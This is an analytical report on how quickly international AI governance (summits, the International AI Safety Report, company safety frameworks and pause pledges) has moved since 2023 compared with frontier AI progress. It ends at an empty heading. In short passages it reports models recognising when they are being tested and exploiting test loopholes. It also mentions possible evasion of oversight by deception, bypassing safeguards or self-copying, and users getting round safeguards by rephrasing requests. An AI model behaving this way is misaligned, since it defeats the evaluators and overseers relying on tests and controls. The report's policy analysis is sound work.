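# The pace of international AI governance since 2023 compared with progress in frontier AI

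## What is being compared, and how elapsed time is counted

International AI governance consists of the agreements, promises and institutions through which governments try to manage artificial intelligence together. Most of it is new. Since 2023 governments have held a series of AI summits, linked their AI testing bodies, opened a treaty for signature, and set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue at the United Nations. Over the same years companies released several generations of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. This report compares how long governments took to produce each of these outcomes with how far AI advanced in the meantime.

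Progress in frontier AI can be measured by the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete. The pace of international governance can be measured by the time between two dates, but every international process has several plausible start and end dates.

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 passed many professional exams but soon went wrong in long tasks. In early 2023, the main international texts on AI were two non-binding documents, the AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019, and the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU, had begun to negotiate a treaty on AI. No government had yet founded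 an AI safety institute, a public body that tests frontier models.

### Why people expect law to lag

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls the worry behind the comparison "the pacing problem". In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he defined it as the situation where "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation".

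Marchant (2011) made a fuller version of the argument seven years earlier in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, which split the problem in two. One part is that lawmakers write rules on the assumption that circumstances will not change. When the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, it set a series of increasingly strict requirements for smoggy areas and tied them to the ozone standard then in force, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the level and the form of the standard. The requirements no longer made sense, and much litigation followed.

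The institutions are also slow and, in Marchant's view, getting slower. Legislatures rarely take up a given subject, and often do so after a disaster. Agencies must do more and more analysis before issuing a rule, and courts follow precedent by design. In the Microsoft antitrust case, a US appeals court had to judge six-year-old conduct and remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

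Counting days measures only the second part. Governments could negotiate quickly and still produce rules that the next generation of models makes pointless, and a text negotiated slowly can stay relevant. Andrew Askland explained why a bad fit matters in his introduction to the book that contains the chapter, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). He argued that judges, legislators and regulators all apply principles to facts, and cannot do this well when they have misunderstood the facts.

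Marchant's evidence for the lag is mostly cases and the testimony of worried experts, and he described some of it as anecdotal. He also conceded that delay is sometimes right, because early rules can lock in an inferior technology. He thought regulating nanotechnology in 2011 would have been premature.

Delay also causes problems, though, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, society could still steer it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are plain, but *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes the book as saying that by then "control has become costly and slow". This is because things such as firms, jobs and habits have come to depend on the technology.

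*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a Technology Liberation Front blog post, treats the Collingridge dilemma as a restatement of the pacing problem. The two overlap but call for different remedies. Faster institutions would solve the pacing problem but not the Collingridge dilemma, because a regulator who acts very early knows too little about the technology.

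*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, accepts that Collingridge's dilemma is real but argues that history refutes the extreme version. Civil aviation became extraordinarily safe, and governments cut pollution from cars after letting millions of dirty ones onto the road. The article counts catching up late as a success only if the damage in the meantime was neither sudden nor irreversible. It also places AI among the harder cases, the "weakly defined" technologies, where one name covers so many capabilities and risks that legislators can easily target the wrong thing. Collingridge himself was less fatalistic than his reputation suggests. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more than they engage with his proposals for getting around it, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct.

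### What each kind of outcome obliges anyone to do

The title of an international document does not reliably show whether it is legally binding. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, that depends on whether the parties intended to create legal rights and duties.

States often call a document a declaration because they want to announce aspirations without taking on obligations. They did this in the Rio Declaration of 1992, and the closing statements of AI summits are of the same kind. However, the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong between Britain and China is a full treaty, and parts of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which was originally non-binding, may since have become customary law, the unwritten rules that states come to accept as binding.

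A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a government or a company that no court or treaty body can enforce. It is close to the strongest international commitment a company can make, because only states and international organisations can make treaties. Even a firmly worded pledge from an AI developer to government ministers is not a treaty.

In a technical network, government bodies agree to work together, for instance on testing methods. The network can be based on a joint statement or a memorandum of understanding. According to the United Nations guide, a memorandum is a less formal instrument that often sets out operational arrangements and needs no ratification. Officials can therefore start a network quickly, and a member can stop taking part without breaking any law.

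UN General Assembly resolutions are generally recommendations to member states, but they take effect inside the UN, where the Assembly can use them to create a panel, give the Secretary-General a task or fund a meeting. A resolution can therefore set up a working institution without a vote in any national parliament, but governments and companies remain free to ignore what the institution finds.

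A treaty is a written agreement, governed by international law, that states or international organisations intend to be binding. Some treaties only set a framework and leave specific duties to later protocols. For example, the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was adopted in 1985, but the limits on ozone-depleting substances came two years later, in the Montreal Protocol.

Treaties also bind in stages, which news reports often blur. According to the Council of Europe's glossary of treaty terms, signature expresses a state's interest in the treaty and its intention to join. Signing does not yet impose the treaty's duties, but the state must avoid defeating the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. A few treaties, mostly routine bilateral ones, do bind on signature alone. Otherwise, the state gives its definitive consent later, by ratifying. The interval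 gives governments time to win approval at home and pass whatever laws the treaty requires. States that did not sign can usually accede instead, with the same legal effect as ratification.

A treaty becomes binding on the date it enters into force, and only on those that have consented to it. Most multilateral treaties require a minimum number of ratifications and then a waiting period before they enter into force. According to the Council of Europe's *The Treaty Office in a Nutshell* (2009), there is no time limit for signing or ratifying that organisation's treaties, and a treaty usually binds a state three months after the state ratifies it.

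### Five milestones

Elapsed time means the number of days between two dated, documented steps of the same process. Five steps are enough to describe nearly all the AI processes since 2023:

1. Public call: a government or official body publicly asks for the outcome.
2. Formal mandate: a body with the authority to do so orders the work.
3. Agreed text: the negotiators or their parent body adopt the final wording.
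4. Start of work: the resulting institution begins the job it exists to do, for example when a panel holds its first meeting. The drafters' own first meeting does not count.
5. Legal force: the duties bind the first states.

Few processes pass through all five. A summit declaration never reaches legal force, and a network may start work before its members have agreed on much of a text. It is therefore easy to compare elapsed times that cover different parts of the process. If a declaration took four months from call to text and a treaty took four years from mandate to legal force, the two figures don't show which moved faster.

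### A worked example: the Budapest Convention

The Convention on Cybercrime, or Budapest Convention, was the first international treaty on computer crime. It is a good test case because the Council of Europe, which later negotiated the AI treaty, produced it, and because the Council's officials documented nearly every step. The usual two dates, listed in the Council of Europe's *Milestones*, are 23 November 2001, when the convention opened for signature, and 1 July 2004, when it entered into force. They are 951 days apart, a little over two and a half years.

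Negotiations on the Convention on Cybercrime had already finished by November 2001. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), the organisation's committee on crime problems decided in November 1996 that experts should draft a binding instrument, and the member governments' deputies set up the drafting committee on 4 February 1997. The drafting committee missed its deadline of 31 December 1999, received another year, and needed three further meetings after that. Ministers adopted the text on 8 November 2001, 678 days after the original deadline.

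| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mandate (4 February 1997) | Agreed text (8 November 2001) | 1,738 |
| Formal mandate | Opening for signature (23 November 2001) | 1,753 |
| Opening for signature | Legal force (1 July 2004) | 951 |
| Formal mandate | Legal force | 2,704 |
| Opening for signature | Force for the United States (1 January 2007) | 1,865 |
| Formal mandate | Force for the United States | 3,618 |

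So the same treaty took 951 days or 2,704, and both numbers are correct.

The starting point can be set even earlier. Peter Csonka, the drafting committee's secretary, recalled in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, a commemorative edition of 2022, that the idea took shape over a drink in a colleague's garden in Delft in the summer of 1996. The Council had already adopted two non-binding recommendations on cybercrime, in 1989 and 1995, before deciding that only a treaty would be enough. Counting from the 1989 recommendation gives about fifteen years. The garden conversation was neither public nor dated to the day, which is a good reason to require a documented starting date, but documents can also give conflicting dates. The explanatory report dates the start of the drafting committee's work to April 1997, while a British minister, in a written answer in Hansard (1999), the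 record of the UK parliament, put it in September.

The end date depends just as much on which event is counted. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2001), the convention needed five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The first five came from Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania. These brought the convention into force but did little to help an investigator who needed evidence from a server in California. The United States, which held much of the relevant data, became bound only in 2007. Britain, Japan and Canada joined between 2011 and 2015. South Africa signed on the day the convention opened for signature but had still not ratified it as of November 2026. When a technology's developers are in a handful of countries, the date those countries become bound may matter more than the date a treaty enters into force.

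The elapsed time is different again if it is counted to the start of oversight work. In 2012, eight years after the convention entered into force, the committee of member states that oversees it began to assess how countries were carrying it out.

More than 80 countries have joined the convention, so none of this makes it a failure. Its officials, who have an interest in its reputation, credit the drafters with "technology-neutral" wording that still applies to crimes nobody had thought of in 2001. Henrik Kaspersen, who chaired the drafting, called the negotiation relatively short given how far apart the parties started, although it overran its deadline by almost two years.

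Experience has not obviously made the later steps quicker. A second additional protocol, on sharing electronic evidence, opened for signature on 12 May 2022, when 22 countries signed it. Another 30 have signed since. On 15 April 2026, 1,434 days after the protocol opened, Costa Rica became only the fourth country to ratify it.

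## The Bletchley summit of 2023 and the scientific report it commissioned

Governments at the first AI summit went from a public call to an agreed text in 147 days. The Budapest Convention took 1,738 days to go from a mandate to an agreed text, but the summit text was a declaration, which is much easier to agree on because it creates no legal duties.

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023, during a visit to Washington. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, promised a summit on AI safety "this autumn" but named no venue. On 24 August, 78 days later, *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* set it for 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. That left 69 days, during which two representatives of the prime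 minister, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, led the talks with other governments. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the hosts published a discussion paper on the risks of frontier AI on 25 October, a week before the meeting. The governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the opening day.

### What the declaration covers and what it leaves out

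*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, lists the EU and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India, Japan, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria. Sunak was especially pleased that China was included. In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he recalled that some people had wanted to leave China out and others had thought it would never agree.

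Sunak also told the summit that every nation represented there had signed the declaration, though signing it did not have the legal meaning of signing a treaty. The UK's own lists do not quite match his claim, because Mexico appears among the countries represented in a statement of 2 November but not in the declaration. New Zealand joined the declaration on 23 October 2024, 357 days after the others.

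The governments wrote that substantial risks could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI systems that do not do what people want. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. This is strong language for a text that both the United States and China accepted.

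The declaration is milder than what people were saying around the summit. A week earlier, Sunak had quoted a statement in which AI experts ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The word "extinction" does not appear in the declaration. On the day the governments agreed it, Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired a roundtable on loss of control, which the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises. The participants thought that current models posed no existential risk, but that nobody had enough evidence to rule it out for future ones. They also raised the possibility of restricting or even pausing some frontier AI development.

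The Bletchley Declaration sets no level of capability at which a developer must stop, and it provides no way to check what anyone does. The only date it gives is 2024, when the governments hope to meet again. It says developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and the governments encourage them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. Each country is to build its own policies, which may differ.

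Participants discussed what the chair's summary calls "more ambitious policies". Several suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Others proposed that developers should have to prove a model safe before deploying it, with the model presumed dangerous until then, or that governments should test models during training. Participants also discussed an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. They agreed to return to these policies at later summits in South Korea and France. At Bletchley, a number of countries and companies made a narrower, voluntary agreement to government-led testing of new models before release, and the UK and the US announced safety institutes that could do it.

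### A report commissioned in a week

The summit's most lasting product was a scientific review. Sunak proposed it on 26 October 2023 in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), modelling it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives governments a shared assessment of climate science. The countries at Bletchley gave the review a formal mandate on 2 November, seven days later.

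The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the mandate for the scientific report. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the work. The scientific report was to summarise existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, without making policy or regulatory recommendations, and come out before the next summit.

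Bengio's team met that deadline with an interim version. According to the UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, it came out on 17 May 2024, the week before the Seoul summit. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives 29 January 2025 as the publication date of the full report, now called the International AI Safety Report. The full report was due in the last quarter of 2024, so it was 29 days late.

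| Publication | Date | Days since mandate | Days since previous publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | 197 | – |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | 454 | 257 |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | 713 | 259 |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | 754 | 41 |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | 824 | 70 |

*2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026) gives the release date of the second edition. Planning for that edition began in February 2025, right after the first came out, so each full report has taken roughly a year to make.

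### Who writes it, and who can object

The rules for producing the report date from 1 February 2024 and are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Under these rules, the chair makes the final decisions on the report's scope, writers and wording. An Expert Advisory Panel of members nominated by governments comments on drafts and must meet at least twice for each report. If the panel cannot agree, the chair decides, and members who still object can have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

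Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which is slow but makes it hard for them to disown the result later. No government can delay Bengio's report in this way, but governments are also less committed to its findings. Publicity material describes the report as "backed by" 30 countries, meaning that those countries nominated reviewers. The first edition carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any of the governments that supported it.

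A team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the panel, along with a group of senior scientists and reviewers from companies and civil society, read a combined draft (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. The writers consider the reviewers' comments but don't have to accept them. Britain pays for much of the report's administration, since the UK's AI Security Institute hosts the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a permanent host.

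In January 2025 the panel had nominees from 30 countries, including the United States and China, and from the EU, the UN and the OECD. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership notice of July 2025 still listed an American, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. Seven months later, the second edition's list of nominating countries omitted the United States. The omission hardly affects the science, because panel members only advise, but it weakens the report's claim to a shared international understanding, because many leading developers are American.

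### What happened between cut-off and publication

The writing period for the first full report ended on 5 December 2024, 55 days before publication. That is quick for a document by 96 experts with reviewers on several continents, but Bengio still thought he had to add a separate note at the front about two developments in that time.

OpenAI shared early test results showing that its model o3 did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. In the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the chair admitted that many experts, including him, had until recently thought the result on a test of abstract reasoning was out of reach. He advised readers of the risk assessments to keep in mind that AI had become more capable since the team wrote them.

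The other was R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Much of o3's improvement came from inference scaling, which means giving a model more computing power to work on each problem. This makes a model expensive to run, which could limit the technique's use, but R1 was evidence that developers were already bringing the cost down. Bengio concluded that the pace of progress might stay high or even accelerate.

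The two developments changed the estimate of how soon some of the report's risks might matter, which is what a government would most want to know when deciding whether to act now. Neither overturned the list of risks itself, and Bengio noted that nobody yet had evidence of o3's effects in the real world.

The second edition had a similar lag. It covers evidence published before December 2025 and came out at least 65 days after the newest of that evidence.

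### Why the team added shorter updates

*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article in Transformer, argues that by the autumn of 2025 an annual report was no longer enough on its own. When the first edition came out, reasoning models (which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering) were new, and nobody knew what they would lead to. Within months, millions of people were using them every day.

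The team responded with Key Updates, short reports that each cover one part of the subject. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 15 October and covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, on risk management and technical safeguards, followed on 25 November (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025).

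Both updates came late in the cycle, which limited their usefulness. Governments had nothing newer from the team for 259 days after the first edition, by which time the cut-off for its evidence was 314 days old. Three publications then arrived within 111 days. An update in the spring of 2025, when reasoning models were spreading, would have done more to close the gap.

### Capabilities and safeguards in the second edition

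The second edition focuses on risks that arise at the frontier and drops subjects the first covered, such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly to complement the UN's scientific panel.

The International AI Safety Report gives two figures for the speed of progress. By late 2025, AI agents, which are systems that act with little supervision, could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The report also cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months. The two figures are consistent, because doubling every seven months means slightly more than tripling in a year. Half an hour is a conservative measure of what the best models could do, because researchers usually report the length of tasks that models complete 50% of the time, which is a less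 strict test than reliable completion.

There is no such figure for safeguards, which Bengio and colleagues describe as improving but still significantly limited. Getting harmful answers out of a model is harder than before, but users can still sometimes do it by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. In 2025 several companies released models with extra protections because they could not rule out in testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models, nearly all of them voluntary. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can remove the protections, and the company cannot recall the model.

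One problem had worsened, according to the report: models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. This matters for the agreements made at Bletchley, which relied heavily on testing before release. The report judged that the systems of late 2025 could not yet escape human control but were improving at skills that would help them do so, such as working autonomously.

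Capabilities were growing at a rapid, measurable rate, but nobody could say how fast safeguards were improving. A government reading the report therefore could not tell how long the present safeguards would be adequate. This does not prove that safeguards are falling behind, since the two have no common unit of measurement.

### Evidence before rules, or in place of them

In October 2023, Sunak said the UK would not "rush to regulate" because nobody can write sensible laws about something they don't yet fully understand. This was the clearest argument for starting with a scientific report. Andrew Askland's point about judges and regulators who misunderstand the facts leads to the same conclusion.

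Events since then give this view some support. If the governments at Bletchley had agreed on strict rules for any model above a certain size, those rules would have relied on an increasingly incomplete indicator of capability. By 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, gains were coming increasingly from work done after a model's initial training and from extra computing power at the time of use. A law that let companies release any model that passed the tests of 2023 would also have become less effective once models began to recognise tests. Both would have repeated the mistake Marchant found in the Clean Air Act, where Congress tied its requirements to a standard that soon changed.

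A report that makes no recommendations can also be defended on political grounds, because governments with very different laws can all support it. The US and China were unlikely to agree on a licensing regime in 2023, but both nominated experts to read Bengio's drafts.

However, the evidence may never be complete enough. The second edition calls this the "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma. The UN panel, which Bengio also co-chairs, gave a blunter warning about waiting in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), it warned that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed. If that is right, putting "evidence first" amounts to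 deciding to accept the risk in the meantime.

The participants at Bletchley also didn't specify any finding that would oblige governments to act, and the report's mandate bars its writers from suggesting one. The writers could report that AI agents can handle tasks three times as long as before, or that tests have become less reliable, and no government would have to respond.

It is harder to establish whether the report has taken the place of rules, because critics would have to show that governments would otherwise have agreed on some. Sunak had rejected early regulation before the summit met, and he proposed the report in the same speech, so his reluctance preceded the report. A few jurisdictions have since begun to turn some of the companies' voluntary practices into legal requirements, which suggests that the report did not stop those that wanted to legislate and at most made waiting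 look more respectable for the others.

The case for waiting for evidence before regulating is weakest for rules that would themselves produce evidence. Bengio and colleagues attribute the main gaps in knowledge about how companies develop their models to a lack of public information, especially about systems that companies use only internally. Developers have commercial reasons, some of them legitimate, to keep this information secret. Even a frequently updated review of published research cannot fill those gaps, but a disclosure requirement could fill some of them. Governments could impose one without first settling how dangerous the models are.

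## Company safety commitments at Seoul in 2024, and the summits in Paris and New Delhi

Some participants at Bletchley wanted to set a point at which a developer would have to stop, but the governments put the question off. They returned to it at the second summit, co-hosted by South Korea and Britain, which opened in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 202 days after the first. Sixteen companies promised to decide which risks were too high to run and to publish their decisions. Ministers promised to work on thresholds that countries would share. Both groups set the next summit as their deadline. It opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, 265 days after the Seoul summit began.

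### What the companies promised

The companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments have eight numbered paragraphs. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the first signatories. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. Samsung Electronics and Naver are from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu AI from China.

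Under paragraphs I to IV, a company assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explains how it chose them, and checks how close each model has come. It describes how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing the model's behaviour or protecting its weights from theft, and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. If no safeguard can bring the risk back down, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

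In the remaining paragraphs, the companies promise to keep improving how they carry out these commitments, to give named people the responsibility and resources for doing so, and to report publicly on their progress, except where openness would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They also promise to explain what part outsiders play. Each company was to show how it met the commitments by publishing a safety framework before the summit in France.

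OpenAI's framework shows what a threshold looks like in practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research group that tests frontier models, quotes two of the framework's levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then requires safeguards even during development.

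The promise to stop goes well beyond the Bletchley Declaration. It covers development as well as release, and it makes no exception for a company whose competitors carry on. However, the company chooses the threshold, tests the model and judges the result. Its home government may contribute to the choice of threshold "as appropriate".

A clause near the top of the text also allows the companies to let their approaches to all eight paragraphs "evolve in the future", as long as they tell the public and give their reasons. A company could therefore drop the promise to stop, explain why, and still argue that it had kept to the commitments, a possibility that had become a practical question two years later.

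### What the ministers promised

On 22 May, the second day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU issued a statement of their own. China had joined the Bletchley Declaration but is missing from this list, although a Chinese company had signed the corporate promise the day before. (Leaders at Seoul also signed a statement of intent on safety science, which led to the institute network.)

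The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) describes two kinds of severe risk. A model might meaningfully help people outside governments make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards, or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without mitigation.

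The ministers' statement was cautiously worded, expressing "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described this as countries agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. Measured against the five milestones, the statement was a public call without a formal mandate, because the ministers did not assign the work to any particular body.

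The two promises depended on each other more than the separate documents suggest. If one company stops at its own threshold while a rival with a higher one continues, the more careful company falls behind, and the public may still face the same risk from the rival's model. A shared threshold would remove much of that disadvantage and give outsiders a standard for judging whether a company's own threshold was sensible.

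### Who published by the deadline

According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), three of the sixteen companies had published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By September 2024, almost four months after the summit, only one more company had published one, the coding start-up Magic, which was not among the original sixteen.

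Several other companies waited until close to the deadline. Meta published its framework and Google DeepMind published a revised one in the days before the Paris summit, and xAI published its first version that February. The UK government was still adding signatories to its list on 7 February, three days before the deadline. Four companies eventually joined the original sixteen.

| Position in December 2025 | Signatories (* joined after the summit) |
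|---|---|
| Had a framework by the time of the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Published one later | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic*, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA*, xAI |
| Published a different kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
| Published no framework | 01.AI*, Inflection AI, MiniMax*, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The grouping follows METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR does not count IBM's summary of its existing governance practices or Samsung's framework for on-device AI as a framework for severe risks. On that count, eight of the twenty signatories had not done what they promised. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the same figure and notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. The other five are American, French, Korean and Emirati, so Chinese companies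 account for only part of the shortfall.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies twice a year, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework when evidence collection ended on 3 June 2026, 478 days after the deadline. Because the commitment is voluntary, the only penalty is damage to their reputations.

Even so, the deadline seems to have had some effect. Three of the original sixteen signatories had frameworks at the time of the Seoul summit, and ten do now, including all those that were building the most capable models. Some would have published anyway, but so many frameworks appeared close to the deadline that it suggests companies did not want to arrive in Paris without one.

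Companies that never signed left a more awkward gap. They included DeepSeek, whose R1 model came out a few weeks before the frameworks were due, and Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among China's best known. The list of signatories covered the frontier developers fairly well in May 2024, but less well by the time the frameworks were due.

### How reviewers judged the frameworks

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that campaigns on AI companies' conduct, issued report cards nine days after the deadline. It concluded that ten of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had failed to fulfil every component of the commitment. Six received an F, and Anthropic had the best grade, a B-. The group found the thresholds vague across all the companies but credited several with addressing the dangers experts worry about most, such as biological weapons and deceptive models.

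METR's comparison relies less on judgement, because it records only whether each framework contains a given element. Of the twelve frameworks in December 2025, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. These elements are the core of the Seoul commitments, so fewer than a third of the twenty signatories had published a framework containing all three.

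Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed assessment in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scoring each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies fell short of that level mostly because they had not adopted what a competitor had already committed to.

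Stelling and colleagues concede that the comparison with nuclear power is harsh on a young industry. They also scored what companies wrote down, which may differ from what the companies do. But some of the weaknesses they found also fall short of the Seoul commitments, in which the companies agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Every framework scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would accept in terms an outsider could verify. The frameworks typically used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

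The least developed measures for reducing risk were those against loss of control, one of the two severe risks the ministers had named. Their median score was 6%. Companies mostly described research they intended to do, which is understandable when nobody has a proven solution. But this weakens the promise to stop, because a company that cannot say which safeguards would be enough cannot easily establish that they are missing.

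Several companies had also added a comparison with their competitors, which the Seoul text does not contain. Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that matched a dangerous rival might not count. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had already created the risk, though it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reasonably argues for such clauses on the grounds that fixed thresholds can put careful companies at a disadvantage without making anyone safer. But the clauses only push standards down. Once one company lowers its standards, the baseline falls for every company that measures itself against the others.

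### The retreat from the promise to stop

Companies often revise their safety frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's since September 2023, five of them since February 2026. Frequent revision is desirable if knowledge about the risks is improving, and the Seoul text allows for it. The changes should be judged by whether they strengthen or weaken the commitments and whether the companies explain them.

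Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" in many places. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The next version referred only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also removed the names of three internal councils that oversaw the framework, and allowed itself to consider how much risk a model added relative to competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. If there was none, the companies did not meet the Seoul text's only condition for changing course.

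Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the company's commitments to pause unilaterally. It published its reasoning at length, which may follow the letter of the Seoul text better than xAI's quiet edits did. But the promise not to develop a model if the risks were too high was the most demanding one any company made in Seoul, and it was unilateral by design. The Seoul text lets companies drop that promise if they explain why, so it was never much of a constraint on a company that had changed its mind.

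The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. They are four of the six companies whose frameworks had contained all three core elements. The institute's index does not cover the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which got an F, objected that the grading penalises companies that release their models' weights, whose customers can build in whatever controls they need. That complaint is fair for some of the 37 indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the document it promised. Stelling and colleagues had independently reported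 Anthropic's change to its pause pledge, and the institute gave Anthropic its best overall grade, a C+, so its reviewers are unlikely to have been biased against the company.

Companies do not release everything they build, even though their promises have weakened. In its own account, the institute gives Mythos, an Anthropic system that found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, as an example of capabilities that companies judged too consequential to release without strong restrictions. Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public in June 2026. Within days, the US Commerce Department used its legal powers under export control rules to order its suspension.

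The companies have also changed what they say about pausing development. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development within days of each other in 2026, and the head of Google DeepMind expressed support too. According to the institute, all of these offers depend on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. The companies did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Governments had said in Seoul that they would work on shared thresholds, which would define the trigger.

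### What became of the ministers' thresholds

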